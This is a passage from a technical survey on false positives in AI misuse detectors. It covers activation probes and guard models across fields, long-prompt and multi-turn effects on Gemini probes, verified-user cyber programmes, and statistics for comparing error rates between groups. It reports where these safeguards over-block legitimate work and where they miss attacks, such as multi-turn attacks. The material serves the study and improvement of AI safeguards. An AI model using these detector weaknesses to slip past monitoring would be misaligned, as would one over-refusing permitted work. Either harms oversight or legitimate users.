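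| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Implied catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% | 14% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% | 15% |
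| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% | 21% |

With Llama, the probe and threshold flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests but none of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. A developer who tested only on XSTest would have found no false positives.

The last column suggests that raising the threshold would fix the false positives but miss most of the misuse. Schwarz also adapted the threshold to the new material by choosing it on some pairs and testing it on others. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still between 23% and 33%, compared with 50% for flagging everything.

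Changing the type of classifier mostly replaced false positives with missed harmful requests. Logistic regression, a support-vector machine and a small neural network, trained on the same 200 requests, flagged 0–21% of the harmless requests in the pairs but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

Within a pair, the harmful request outscored its harmless partner 83–93% of the time, a better result than the overall AUROC suggests. This is probably because a topic raises or lowers both scores together, so a harmless request about a grave topic can outscore a harmful one about a milder topic. Thresholds for narrow topics would therefore work better than one for a whole field, but few developers would have enough labelled data to set them. Even with such thresholds, if harmful and harmless scores within each topic were normally distributed with equal spread, a ranking accuracy of 83–93% would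 mean catching only about 16–41% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate.

These probes were trained on very little data, so production detectors should do better. The pairs are also synthetic, and other developers had altered two of the five models to refuse less. But Schwarz found large drops in AUROC on three further sets, with 380 pairs in total, so the result does not depend on one small collection.

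### False-positive rates by field

Ordinary medical questions set off guard models less often than Schwarz's pairs set off his probes. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several guard models on 1,100 harmful medical queries and 1,000 benign ones. According to the paper's appendix, a small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 6.4% of the benign queries and ShieldGemma, Google's open guard model, flagged 1.3%, while each blocked over 98% of the harmful ones. The main results table instead gives false-positive rates of 7.4% and 5.3%, and lists 1,044 harmful queries (94.9%) as blocked by ShieldGemma. Llama Guard's figures are reasonably consistent, but ShieldGemma's false-positive rate could be much lower than Llama Guard's or only slightly lower.

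At a rate of 6.4%, a detector would flag 640 of the 10,000 harmless questions a medical assistant might receive in a day. The rate for clinicians could be higher, because the appendix describes the benign queries as medical licensing exam questions, which rarely resemble a request to harm someone. The paper's examples of wrongly blocked queries do resemble such requests. One is about which drug combinations relieve severe breathlessness in dying patients, and another is about which infusion rates of two sedating drugs suppress breathing and how to prevent this. OpenAI's moderation service flagged at most 0.2% of benign queries but caught only 46% of harmful ones.

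*EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared finance, medicine and law directly. Its test set has 2,275 items, and the benign prompts draw on Wikipedia articles about technical terms that could also appear in harmful requests. The table lists results for prompts in finance, medicine and law, in that order. WildGuard is an open guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, and ExpGuard is the paper's own model.

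| Guard model | False-positive rate, default threshold | Catch rate, default threshold | Catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.6% / 15.6% / 7.5% | 60.4% / 60.1% / 54.0% | 48.3% / 21.4% / 36.9% |
| WildGuard | 3.9% / 2.9% / 2.8% | 75.5% / 70.0% / 80.5% | 66.8% / 59.3% / 74.9% |
| ExpGuard | 2.3% / 2.1% / 2.8% | 90.3% / 85.8% / 92.3% | 86.5% / 83.7% / 88.5% |

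At its default threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged benign medical prompts more than three times as often as benign financial ones, while catching the same share of misuse. The last column appears to use a separate threshold for each field, because the overall figure that Choi and colleagues report for ExpGuard, 86.2%, is the plain average of the three fields' results. If so, Llama Guard 3 would have the same false-positive rate in every field but would catch less than half as much misuse in medicine as in finance. Its main problem in medicine would then be that it gives benign and harmful prompts overlapping scores.

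The field with the most false positives varies by guard model. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark that covers eight fields and shares its name with the multilingual guard model PolyGuard. They took safety rules from each field's official policies, generated unsafe examples that break a rule, and rewrote these into safe examples on the same topic. The table shows F1 and catch rate for law and cybersecurity. The last two columns are estimates derived from F1, assuming equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

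| Guard model | Law: F1 / catch rate | Security: F1 / catch rate | Estimated false-positive rate, law | Estimated false-positive rate, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 62.2 / 86.6% | 88.0 / 86.2% | 92% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.6 / 65.8% | 83.5 / 75.9% | 67% | 6% |
| WildGuard | 76.4 / 63.8% | 80.2 / 86.2% | 3% | 29% |
| Granite Guardian, 3 billion parameters | 80.2 / 74.3% | 85.0 / 90.0% | 11% | 22% |

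Llama Guard 2 caught about 86% of unsafe examples in both law and security, but it probably flagged far more safe examples in law. Its F1 score in law was 62.2, lower than the 66.7 a detector would get by flagging everything. WildGuard, by contrast, had few false positives in law and many more in security. A company therefore cannot assume that one field is always harder, and replacing its guard model may shift false positives from one group of users to another.

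The estimated rates are rough, so only the large differences between fields mean much. The same formula gives ShieldGemma's smaller version an impossible false-positive rate of over 100% in security, probably because the published scores are averages over several risk categories.

### Training on data from the field

When Schwarz trained probes on some of his matched pairs and tested them on others, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. On two of his other sets of pairs, the same probes reached 0.930–0.982. The activations therefore contained the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but probes trained on the broad data had not learned to use it. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, so some of the improvement may come from patterns in how language models phrase the two kinds of request.

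ExpGuard applies the same idea on a larger scale. Choi and colleagues built its specialist training data in four steps:

1. They collected technical terms from Wikipedia's pages on finance, healthcare and law, then used automatic filters and three human reviewers to choose 2,646 that could appear in harmful requests.
2. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts around each term, such as a request to hide large "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in the value assigned to an asset. It also wrote benign prompts from related Wikipedia articles.
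3. Three language models from different companies assigned each prompt to one of 13 categories of harm or to a harmless category.
4. The team kept a prompt only if at least two models chose the same category and the result matched the prompt's intended label.

ExpGuard's final training set combines about 20,000 specialist examples with about 37,000 general ones. Without the specialist examples, its F1 on the specialist test prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's 84.4. Nearly all of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on these prompts therefore comes from the specialist data.

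Descriptions of the dataset may overstate the role of experts. Team members with banking experience checked the finance part of the test set and agreed closely with the language models' labels. No doctors or lawyers checked the other two parts, and language models labeled the generated training prompts. In both the training and test sets, GPT-4o produced the harmful and benign prompts from different instructions. A guard model could therefore score well by learning differences in style, without understanding medicine or law, much as naive Bayes did on the older datasets.

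Specialist training also did not eliminate false positives outside specialist fields. ExpGuard flagged 10.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 1.2% for WildGuard and 3.2% for Llama Guard 3. ExpGuard also performed worse on AI responses than on prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 83.3% of harmful responses in finance but only 42.7% in medicine, where WildGuard detected slightly more.

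### Looking for more than one suspicious token

Long conversations can also cause false positives, because a single technical term can push a streaming probe's running score over the threshold. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to reduce this problem in conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Earlier probes still produced false positives despite being trained on many benign conversations from these fields, so the researchers changed the training objective.

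He and colleagues started with the probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which averages token scores over the latest 16 tokens. If ordinary tokens score −2 and one alarming word scores 10, a window containing that word averages −1.25, still below zero, while a window of tokens that each score 3 averages 3. But a few words can still push the average above zero if the probe learns to give them extremely high scores. He and colleagues argue that the older training method encourages this because it puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring windows.

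They made two changes. During training, the score for a whole conversation is now the average of its eight highest windows. In symbols, if $\bar z_t$ is the average over the 16 tokens ending at token $t$, and $\mathcal{T}_8$ is the set of the eight highest windows,

$$z = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}_8}\bar z_t.$$

A benign conversation therefore counts as correctly scored only if its eight most suspicious windows have a low average score. The second change penalizes uneven scores within a benign conversation, which discourages isolated spikes. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well made detection worse in some tests, because harmful content is often confined to a few passages.

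Each window starts one token after the last, so a single word falls inside up to 16 of them. The eight windows can therefore all come from the same part of the conversation, which means the method requires less independent evidence than "eight windows" implies.

It still worked considerably better in tests on biology. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, but He and colleagues report a gain of 35.55% in the catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate. They probably mean percentage points, since the 16.80% gain they report in log-space AUROC is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%. Log-space AUROC covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lower ones.

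Specialist conversations remained harder to classify than ordinary ones. In the chemistry tests, He and colleagues compared the same harmful prompts with different sets of benign ones. With Llama, the new probe's log-space AUROC was 87.6% against random harmless chats but 68.0% against harmless chats about chemistry. The researchers also wrote 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and translation requests, that contained terms associated with biological weapons. Every method did worse on these, including a fine-tuned language model, although the new probe's AUROC was higher than the older one's by 1.5 percentage points with Llama and 2.7 with Qwen.

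The new probe correctly allowed a novelist's request for disease names that mentioned "Neo-Ebola", while the older probe flagged it. Both had trouble with requests for advice on playing *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. He et al. acknowledge that long professional discussions remain a weakness because they contain technical language throughout. Requiring sustained evidence helps when the alarming words are incidental, but it may not help a virologist whose whole conversation is about viruses.

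### When the text does not settle intent

Some requests are dual-use, meaning that the same information serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Schwarz writes the correct label as

$$H = h(T, I, C),$$

where $T$ is the text, $I$ is the user's intent and $C$ is the context, such as their job and whether they have permission. A detector that receives only $T$ has to give identical texts the same score. Suppose that 1,000 people send the same question about how a piece of malware avoids antivirus software, and that 990 are defenders and 10 are attackers. The detector can flag all of them, with 990 false positives, or none of them, with 10 misses. More training data would not help.

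Whether those 990 flags are false positives depends on the company's policy. They are false positives if the policy is based on the user's intent. If it prohibits giving the information to anyone, all 1,000 flags are correct, and the measured false-positive rate falls without any change to the detector. The instructions that He and colleagues wrote for a language-model classifier partly follow the second approach. Under them, a conversation counts as harmful if it would enable a biological attack despite its academic or hypothetical framing, even though the person asking may be a genuine researcher.

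Researchers also disagree about how to treat a user's stated reasons. Schwarz's rules count authorised defensive work as harmless, and the probes can use a statement of authorisation if it appears in the text. Li, Sun and colleagues use a professional framing as a disguise in about 40% of the harmful queries they wrote, such as a claim to be preparing a toxicology report. Both choices are reasonable for a test, but a detector trained on one set of labels could look unreliable when tested on the other. Information from outside the conversation, such as verified access for professionals, can supply some of the missing context.

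Several of the published examples from Choi and colleagues are similarly debatable. One prompt labelled harmful is a question about how to make a risk-free profit from arbitrage betting, which exploits differences between bookmakers' odds. According to the accompanying explanation, this is not always illegal but may break a betting site's rules. Another is a question about how to give a nutrient enema, labelled harmful partly because of the danger if an untrained person does it. If a nurse sent that prompt and a detector flagged it, the flag would count as correct under the benchmark even though it would be a false positive in a hospital.

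Even with written rules, labels can be too inaccurate to measure a low false-positive rate. When Schwarz had a language model independently label his 900 requests, its labels matched his on 94.2%. If 1% of the prompts labelled benign are actually harmful, a perfect detector will appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%. A difference of one or two percentage points between medicine and finance could therefore come from labelling errors alone.

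## Product surfaces and verified users

A security engineer can send the same question from a chat window, through an app built on the model's API, or from a coding agent that has just read a hundred files. Her intent is the same each time, but the detector receives different text and may score it differently. Long inputs are the clearest problem because many detectors flag an input if any part of it scores above the threshold, though better probe designs can largely solve this. Companies also relax their safeguards for users who verify their identity, which helps registered security professionals but does little for other people whose harmless work triggers a detector.

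### What the surface adds to a request

The text that a misuse detector scores varies by product. A chat message may be a few sentences long. An API call often begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes for an app. In a security product, those instructions add security vocabulary to every request, which could raise the misuse scores of all its users. A coding agent adds source files, error messages and web pages that the user didn't type.

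Anthropic's checks cover all of this material, which may explain what the security researcher van de Meer describes in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026). He was using the coding agent Claude Code for work he did not consider offensive when a classifier labelled his session "cyber" and a weaker model took over. The same thing had happened a few times while he was tracing a bug in the operating system FreeBSD.

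According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a user who switches back to the stronger model after a flag may trigger the check again if the original request is still in the conversation. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers flagged requests by default. Through the API, a flagged request stops unless the developer has set up a fallback, so a false positive can leave an app's user with no answer.

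### Why longer inputs cause more false flags

Suppose a detector flags an input whenever its highest-scoring token is above the threshold. If each harmless token has a chance $p$ of scoring that high, the risk adds up over $n$ tokens as it does over a user's repeated prompts. With independent tokens, the chance of a false flag is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The table uses $p$ = 1 in 100,000.

| Harmless input | Tokens | Chance of a false flag |
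|---|---|---|
| Chat message | 200 | 0.2% |
| Long conversation | 5,000 | 4.9% |
| Coding session | 50,000 | 39.3% |
| Large code repository | 900,000 | 99.99% |

False positives also accumulate across turns. If turns were independent, a detector that flags 1% of harmless turns would flag about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations at least once. The rate usually rises more slowly than this because neighbouring tokens and turns are not independent.

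A higher threshold for long inputs would lower the false-positive rate, but the detector would miss more misuse. If token scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold in this example is 4.26. Keeping the false-positive rate at 0.2% for 900,000 tokens requires a threshold of 5.87. If the highest token score in an attack has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the catch rate drops from 96% to 55%.

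Averaging over all tokens has the opposite fault. If 100 tokens of an attack each score 10 and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt each score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as with no attack.

### How the Gemini probes handled long prompts

In their January 2026 study of cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues found both faults. To make long benign prompts, they took harmless coding requests from user traffic and added code from related public repositories before or after each one. The resulting prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Because the original requests were short and ordinary, this comes close to testing the effect of length alone. The researchers made long attack prompts in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

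The table compares several probes with a prompted classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads each input along with written instructions for judging it. Every probe except the marked one was trained only on short inputs.

| Detector | How it combines tokens | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
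| Attention probe | Weighted average of all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear probe, running average | Highest value of the running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | Highest token for each head | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention probe | Highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | Weighted average of all tokens | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
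| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reads the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token, and most have several "heads", each with its own weights and scores. In a very long prompt, a short attack can still have little effect on the weighted average. MultiMax instead takes the highest token score from each head and adds them up. With 20 heads, it caught every long attack but flagged four out of five harmless prompts. A version with fewer heads flagged 7.8% of harmless prompts. Results for probes of this type varied a great deal with their random starting values, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

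The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, is a compromise. For each head, it takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. With $\alpha_j$ for the weight of token $j$ and $v_j$ for its score, the value for the window ending at token $t$ is

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}.$$

A short attack can fill a window however long the prompt is, while the tokens around a single odd token usually dilute its effect. The false-positive rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%, far less than the calculation that assumes independent tokens would suggest. Most of the added code evidently scored well below the threshold.

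Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the training chips' memory. The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve tested about 2,500 probe designs. The final design, which also relies on the highest values across tokens, flagged 1.7% of long benign prompts and missed 4.8% of long attacks.

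These results cover one kind of long input, a coding request surrounded by related code. A coding agent working on a security tool reads much more suspicious material, so the false-positive rate on its inputs could be considerably higher.

### Choosing one threshold for several surfaces

Kramár and colleagues trained on ordinary traffic from one Google product, then set and tested the threshold on traffic from another. They set it on non-coding prompts and tested it on coding prompts, so the published rates show how well the threshold carried over to a different kind of work. They did not use long or multi-turn inputs to set the threshold.

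In their error measure, false positives on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. With hard benign prompts left out at this stage, setting the threshold amounts to choosing the $t$ that minimises

$$\frac{50\,\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{ordinary}}(t)+5\,\mathrm{FNR}_{\text{short attacks}}(t)}{55},$$

where FNR is the false-negative rate, or the share of attacks missed. Avoiding one false positive per 1,000 ordinary prompts is therefore worth missing one more attack in 100.

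An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but the researchers changed the weight because the probes missed too many attacks. The table shows the rolling attention probe under both weightings. The two columns may also come from different training runs, since the researchers picked the best of 100 runs each time.

| Input | Error | Missed attacks weighted 5 | Missed attacks weighted 1 |
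|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Long coding prompts | Flagged | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Hard benign security prompts | Flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Benign multi-turn security conversations | Flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |

The stricter setting reduced false positives on every surface, most of all in multi-turn security conversations. But it also raised the share of multi-turn attacks that the probe missed from a quarter to almost two fifths. Giving multi-turn conversations their own higher threshold would cause a similar increase in missed attacks. The multi-turn rates are also imprecise. The published percentages for benign multi-turn conversations are all consistent with a test set of 61 conversations, in which 11.5% would be seven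 false positives and 1.6% would be one.

### Adding a second classifier

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a prompted language model, which takes more compute because it has to process the whole input again. The system passes inputs that the probe scores below a lower threshold and flags those above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest.

This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The share of inputs sent to Flash is given as 8% in the paper's main text and about 3% in an appendix. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the improvement in accuracy is much less certain than the cost saving.

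Security users might not benefit from combining the probe with Flash. On its own, Flash flagged 14.1% of hard benign security prompts and 19.7% of benign multi-turn security conversations, about twice the probe's rates. It still had the lowest weighted error of any single detector in the main results (2.04%, against 2.64% for the selected probe), partly because it flagged fewer ordinary prompts, which the formula weights heavily. Kramár and colleagues report only the combination's overall weighted error, so its false-positive rate among security users could be higher than the probe's even though its overall error is lower.

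### Separate safeguards for verified users

Some companies let security professionals apply for weaker safeguards. Verified users are effectively a separate group with their own rules, alongside the groups defined by language or specialist field.

Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Secure coding is supposed to remain available, and the company is still trying to reduce false positives there. By contrast, Anthropic often intends to block penetration tests, even if the tester has the client's permission. Since October 2026, testers and other security workers have been able to apply for the three tiers of access described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

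| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

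Administrators assign access by workspace in the developer console and by role in the enterprise product. On the smaller Team plan, access applies to everyone. Some activities are prohibited at every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. Safeguards for biology and other fields stay the same, and Anthropic warns that verified users may still be blocked from doing permitted work.

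OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a similar pilot in February, alongside the company's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for advanced testing and vulnerability research.

Whether a user gets reduced safeguards also depends on the model and the product surface. OpenAI leaves reduced safeguards off by default. An administrator has to enable them, and in the Codex app the user also has to switch them on. With GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the company's two API formats always applies the standard safeguards. With the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users get the standard safeguards, and only organisations can apply for Red. An independent researcher who passes verification may therefore see no difference on that model.

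### What deployment evidence shows

Neither company's programme description gives a false-positive rate for any tier or for unverified users. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether a tier raises a threshold, turns off a classifier or changes which requests count as misuse. Its billing rules do provide a partial ranking of false-positive rates by category. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any answer appears, and says false-positive rates are lowest in those categories. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, so the rate there is presumably higher, by an unknown amount.

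After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, users filed more than 30 GitHub reports that month about blocks on apparently harmless work in Claude Code. The figure comes from SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises a story in The Register. The blocked material included Russian prompts, structural biology work and cybersecurity lessons. Some users with approved exemptions found that they did not work through the API. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, one commenter blamed Anthropic's filters and described "a lot of false positives on legit code".

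These reports show that false positives occurred on several surfaces, but not how often. If one in 100 wrongly flagged sessions led to a GitHub report, thirty reports would imply 3,000 false positives. That is 0.3% of a million harmless sessions but 0.003% of 100 million. Complaints could also increase because more people are using the product. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) similarly reports high refusal rates among cyber defenders without giving figures.

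A model can refuse a request because of its training even when no detector has flagged it. System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, often report these refusals, but a low refusal rate in a system card doesn't show that a separate detector has a low false-positive rate.

In August 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue removed the external safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model itself unchanged. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced cybersecurity requests with the safeguards and 2.0% without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Removing the safeguards made almost no difference for these requests because the model itself refused nearly all of them. The requests include bypassing authentication and building chains of exploits, and OpenAI doesn't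 label them as benign, so the 98.5% that Sol didn't complete with the safeguards is not a false-positive rate.

### Benefits and costs of verification

Verification gives the company information that isn't in the prompt. In the earlier example, 990 defenders and 10 attackers send the same question about malware. If 60% of the defenders and one attacker pass verification, and the company blocks the question only for unverified users, false positives fall from 990 to 396 and the company misses one attacker. But every unverified defender is still blocked, so their false-positive rate on the question remains 100%.

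The benefit depends on keeping attackers, including those who steal accounts, out of the verified group, so companies ask for more than a name. Anthropic requires individuals to show a government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. It also requires nearly all participants to let it retain their data. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys since September 2026.

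Anthropic says reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand, so approval could come too late for a short contract. Van de Meer's application went more smoothly. He showed his ID, described his work and pointed to his blog and public profiles as evidence. He also agreed with the restriction. But the programme did not cover Opus 5.5, the model that had flagged him, until the following month.

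People outside established organisations have fewer options. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's upper two tiers, and a small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Users of Anthropic's free plan can't join. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names mostly large banks and technology companies among the first participants, although OpenAI also gave grants to smaller security firms. Stricter requirements for more dangerous work are reasonable, but some legitimate researchers can't meet them and so face the same false-positive rate as before.

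Verification also does little for people who don't think of themselves as security workers. A programmer whose agent reads an alarming error log, or a Russian speaker blocked during ordinary work, has no obvious reason to apply for a cybersecurity programme. To help them, the company has to improve the detector or change the threshold for that language or surface. Adjusting by surface is easier than adjusting by language, because the company already knows which product a request came from and how long it is.

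## Measuring differences between groups from limited data

Before a company sets a different threshold for one language or product, it needs to know whether the detector really flags more benign inputs there. Test sets often have only a few hundred benign inputs per group, so some groups will look worse than others by chance. The choice of benign inputs can also affect the measured rate more than the group does. In tests on Southeast Asian languages, the same guard model flagged 4% of safe prompts in one set and 61% in another.

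### The uncertainty in one group's rate

Suppose a detector flags 2 of 100 harmless Swahili prompts. The textbook 95% confidence interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, even though a rate cannot be negative. If the detector had flagged none of the prompts, the same method would give an interval from 0% to 0%, although the true rate could still be above zero.

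The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, using the standard error that each possible rate implies. For a measured rate $\hat f$ in $n$ benign inputs, with $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat f+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat f$ = 0.02 and $n$ = 100, this gives 3.8% plus or minus 3.2 percentage points, or about 0.6% to 7.0%. The detector's true false-positive rate in Swahili could therefore be below a 1% target or about seven times as high as the target. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and a mixed variety called Surzhyk, uses Wilson intervals because the textbook ones are unreliable at its sample sizes.

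The same formula gives wide intervals for some earlier results. The retrained Taiwanese guard model flagged 1 of 532 harmless prompts, so its true rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 1.1%. If the Gemini probe flagged 7 of 61 benign multi-turn security conversations, the interval is 5.7% to 21.8%.

### Why the largest gap is misleading

A simple way to summarise inequality is to subtract the lowest group's false-positive rate from the highest. This exaggerates the difference because the highest measured rate is likely to be too high by chance, and the lowest too low. Sabadin and colleagues simulated detectors with a true error rate of 10% in every group and recorded the average gap in percentage points.

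| Number of groups | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

These figures follow from the standard error, which is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/100}$, or 3 percentage points, for 100 cases and a true rate of 10%. The highest and lowest of ten normally distributed values are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, which gives a gap of 9.2 points. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the standard error and therefore the gap.

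*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found the same upward bias in three other common measures: the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, the largest deviation from the average, and the variance between groups. A company that groups its users into 40 languages, and separately into 15 age bands, may therefore find more inequality between languages than between age bands only because each language has fewer users. It might then retrain the detector to remove a difference that doesn't exist, and make it worse for everyone.

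### From the bootstrap to a permutation test

Analysts often use a bootstrap to put an interval around a statistic such as the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. They draw new samples with replacement from each group's results, recalculate the gap each time and keep the middle 95% of the values. This works badly here because the gap can't be negative, so the resampled gaps can't fall on both sides of zero. Resampling also adds noise to data that are already noisy, which tends to widen the gap further. Sabadin and colleagues ran simulations with ten groups and found that the bootstrap interval never included a true gap of zero, and included a true gap of 10 points in only 64–76% of runs instead of the intended 95%.

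A permutation test instead estimates the gap that chance would produce if every group had the same false-positive rate:

1. Pool the benign inputs from all groups and note which ones the detector flagged.
2. Shuffle these outcomes across the groups, keeping the number of inputs in each group fixed.
3. Calculate the gap between the highest and lowest rates.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

The average of the shuffled gaps is the gap expected if the detector served all groups equally. The p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the observed gap. With ten groups of 100 inputs each and an overall rate of 10%, about one shuffle in 20 produces a gap of more than 13 points, so an observed gap of 12 would be weak evidence of a real difference. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the observed gap in false-positive rates across eleven languages was 11.2 points, and the expected gap was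 11.6.

Shuffling inputs one by one is a mistake when they come in clusters. Sabadin and colleagues shuffled whole sentence templates, because a detector tends to treat sentences from the same template alike. For missed implicit hate, this made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as for independent sentences, so about 140 sentences per language carried only as much information as 50 independent ones.

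A permutation test of false-positive rates should also leave misuse inputs out of the shuffle. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, simulated a classifier with identical error rates in two groups, one with 80% positive cases and the other with 20%. A test that shuffled all cases together gave a significant difference in false-negative rates in 12% of runs, against an intended 5%, and a bootstrap test did so in 11%. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard error, in both the real data and every shuffle, lowered the shuffle test's rate to 4.9%. The same problem would arise with false-positive rates when groups have different shares of misuse.

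### Correcting the spread between groups

The permutation test shows whether a difference is likely to be real. To estimate how much the true rates vary, Lum and colleagues subtract the variance that sampling alone would produce. For $K$ groups with measured rates $\hat f_g$, an unweighted average $\bar f$ and $n_g$ benign inputs each, the corrected variance is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_g(\hat f_g-\bar f)^2-\frac{1}{K}\sum_g\frac{\hat f_g(1-\hat f_g)}{n_g}.$$

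Suppose ten groups with 100 inputs each have measured rates of around 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The observed variance is 16 squared points, and sampling accounts for about 9 of them. That leaves 7, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If the subtraction gives a negative variance, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

A bootstrap interval for this variance needs a second correction, because resampling roughly doubles the sampling noise. Lum and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated groups of about 50 people. When all groups had the same true performance, intervals with only the first correction never included the correct value, while intervals with both corrections included it in over 99% of runs. When true performance differed between groups, intervals with both corrections included the correct value in 93–95% of runs. On census data, uncorrected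 intervals suggested that an income classifier's true-positive rate varied by race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

The variance doesn't show which group has the problem, so Sabadin and colleagues recommend also reporting the worst group's rate and its interval. That rate is probably an overestimate, because the company picked the group for having the highest measured rate. A fresh sample from the group would give a less biased estimate.

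### How many benign inputs are enough

In the simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, about 200 cases per group gave an 80% chance of detecting one group with an error rate of 20% when the others had 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% took about 800 cases per group. These numbers change little between 5 and 20 groups, but each combination that a company wants to compare counts as a separate group. Ten languages on three product surfaces make 30 groups, which would need 24,000 benign inputs at 800 per group.

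Production detectors often have false-positive rates of 1% or 0.1%. Comparing groups at these rates requires much larger samples because flags are rare. At 0.1%, a thousand benign inputs produce one flag on average, and a thousand from a group with double the rate produce two. The first row below comes from the simulations, and the other rows are scaled from it with a normal approximation.

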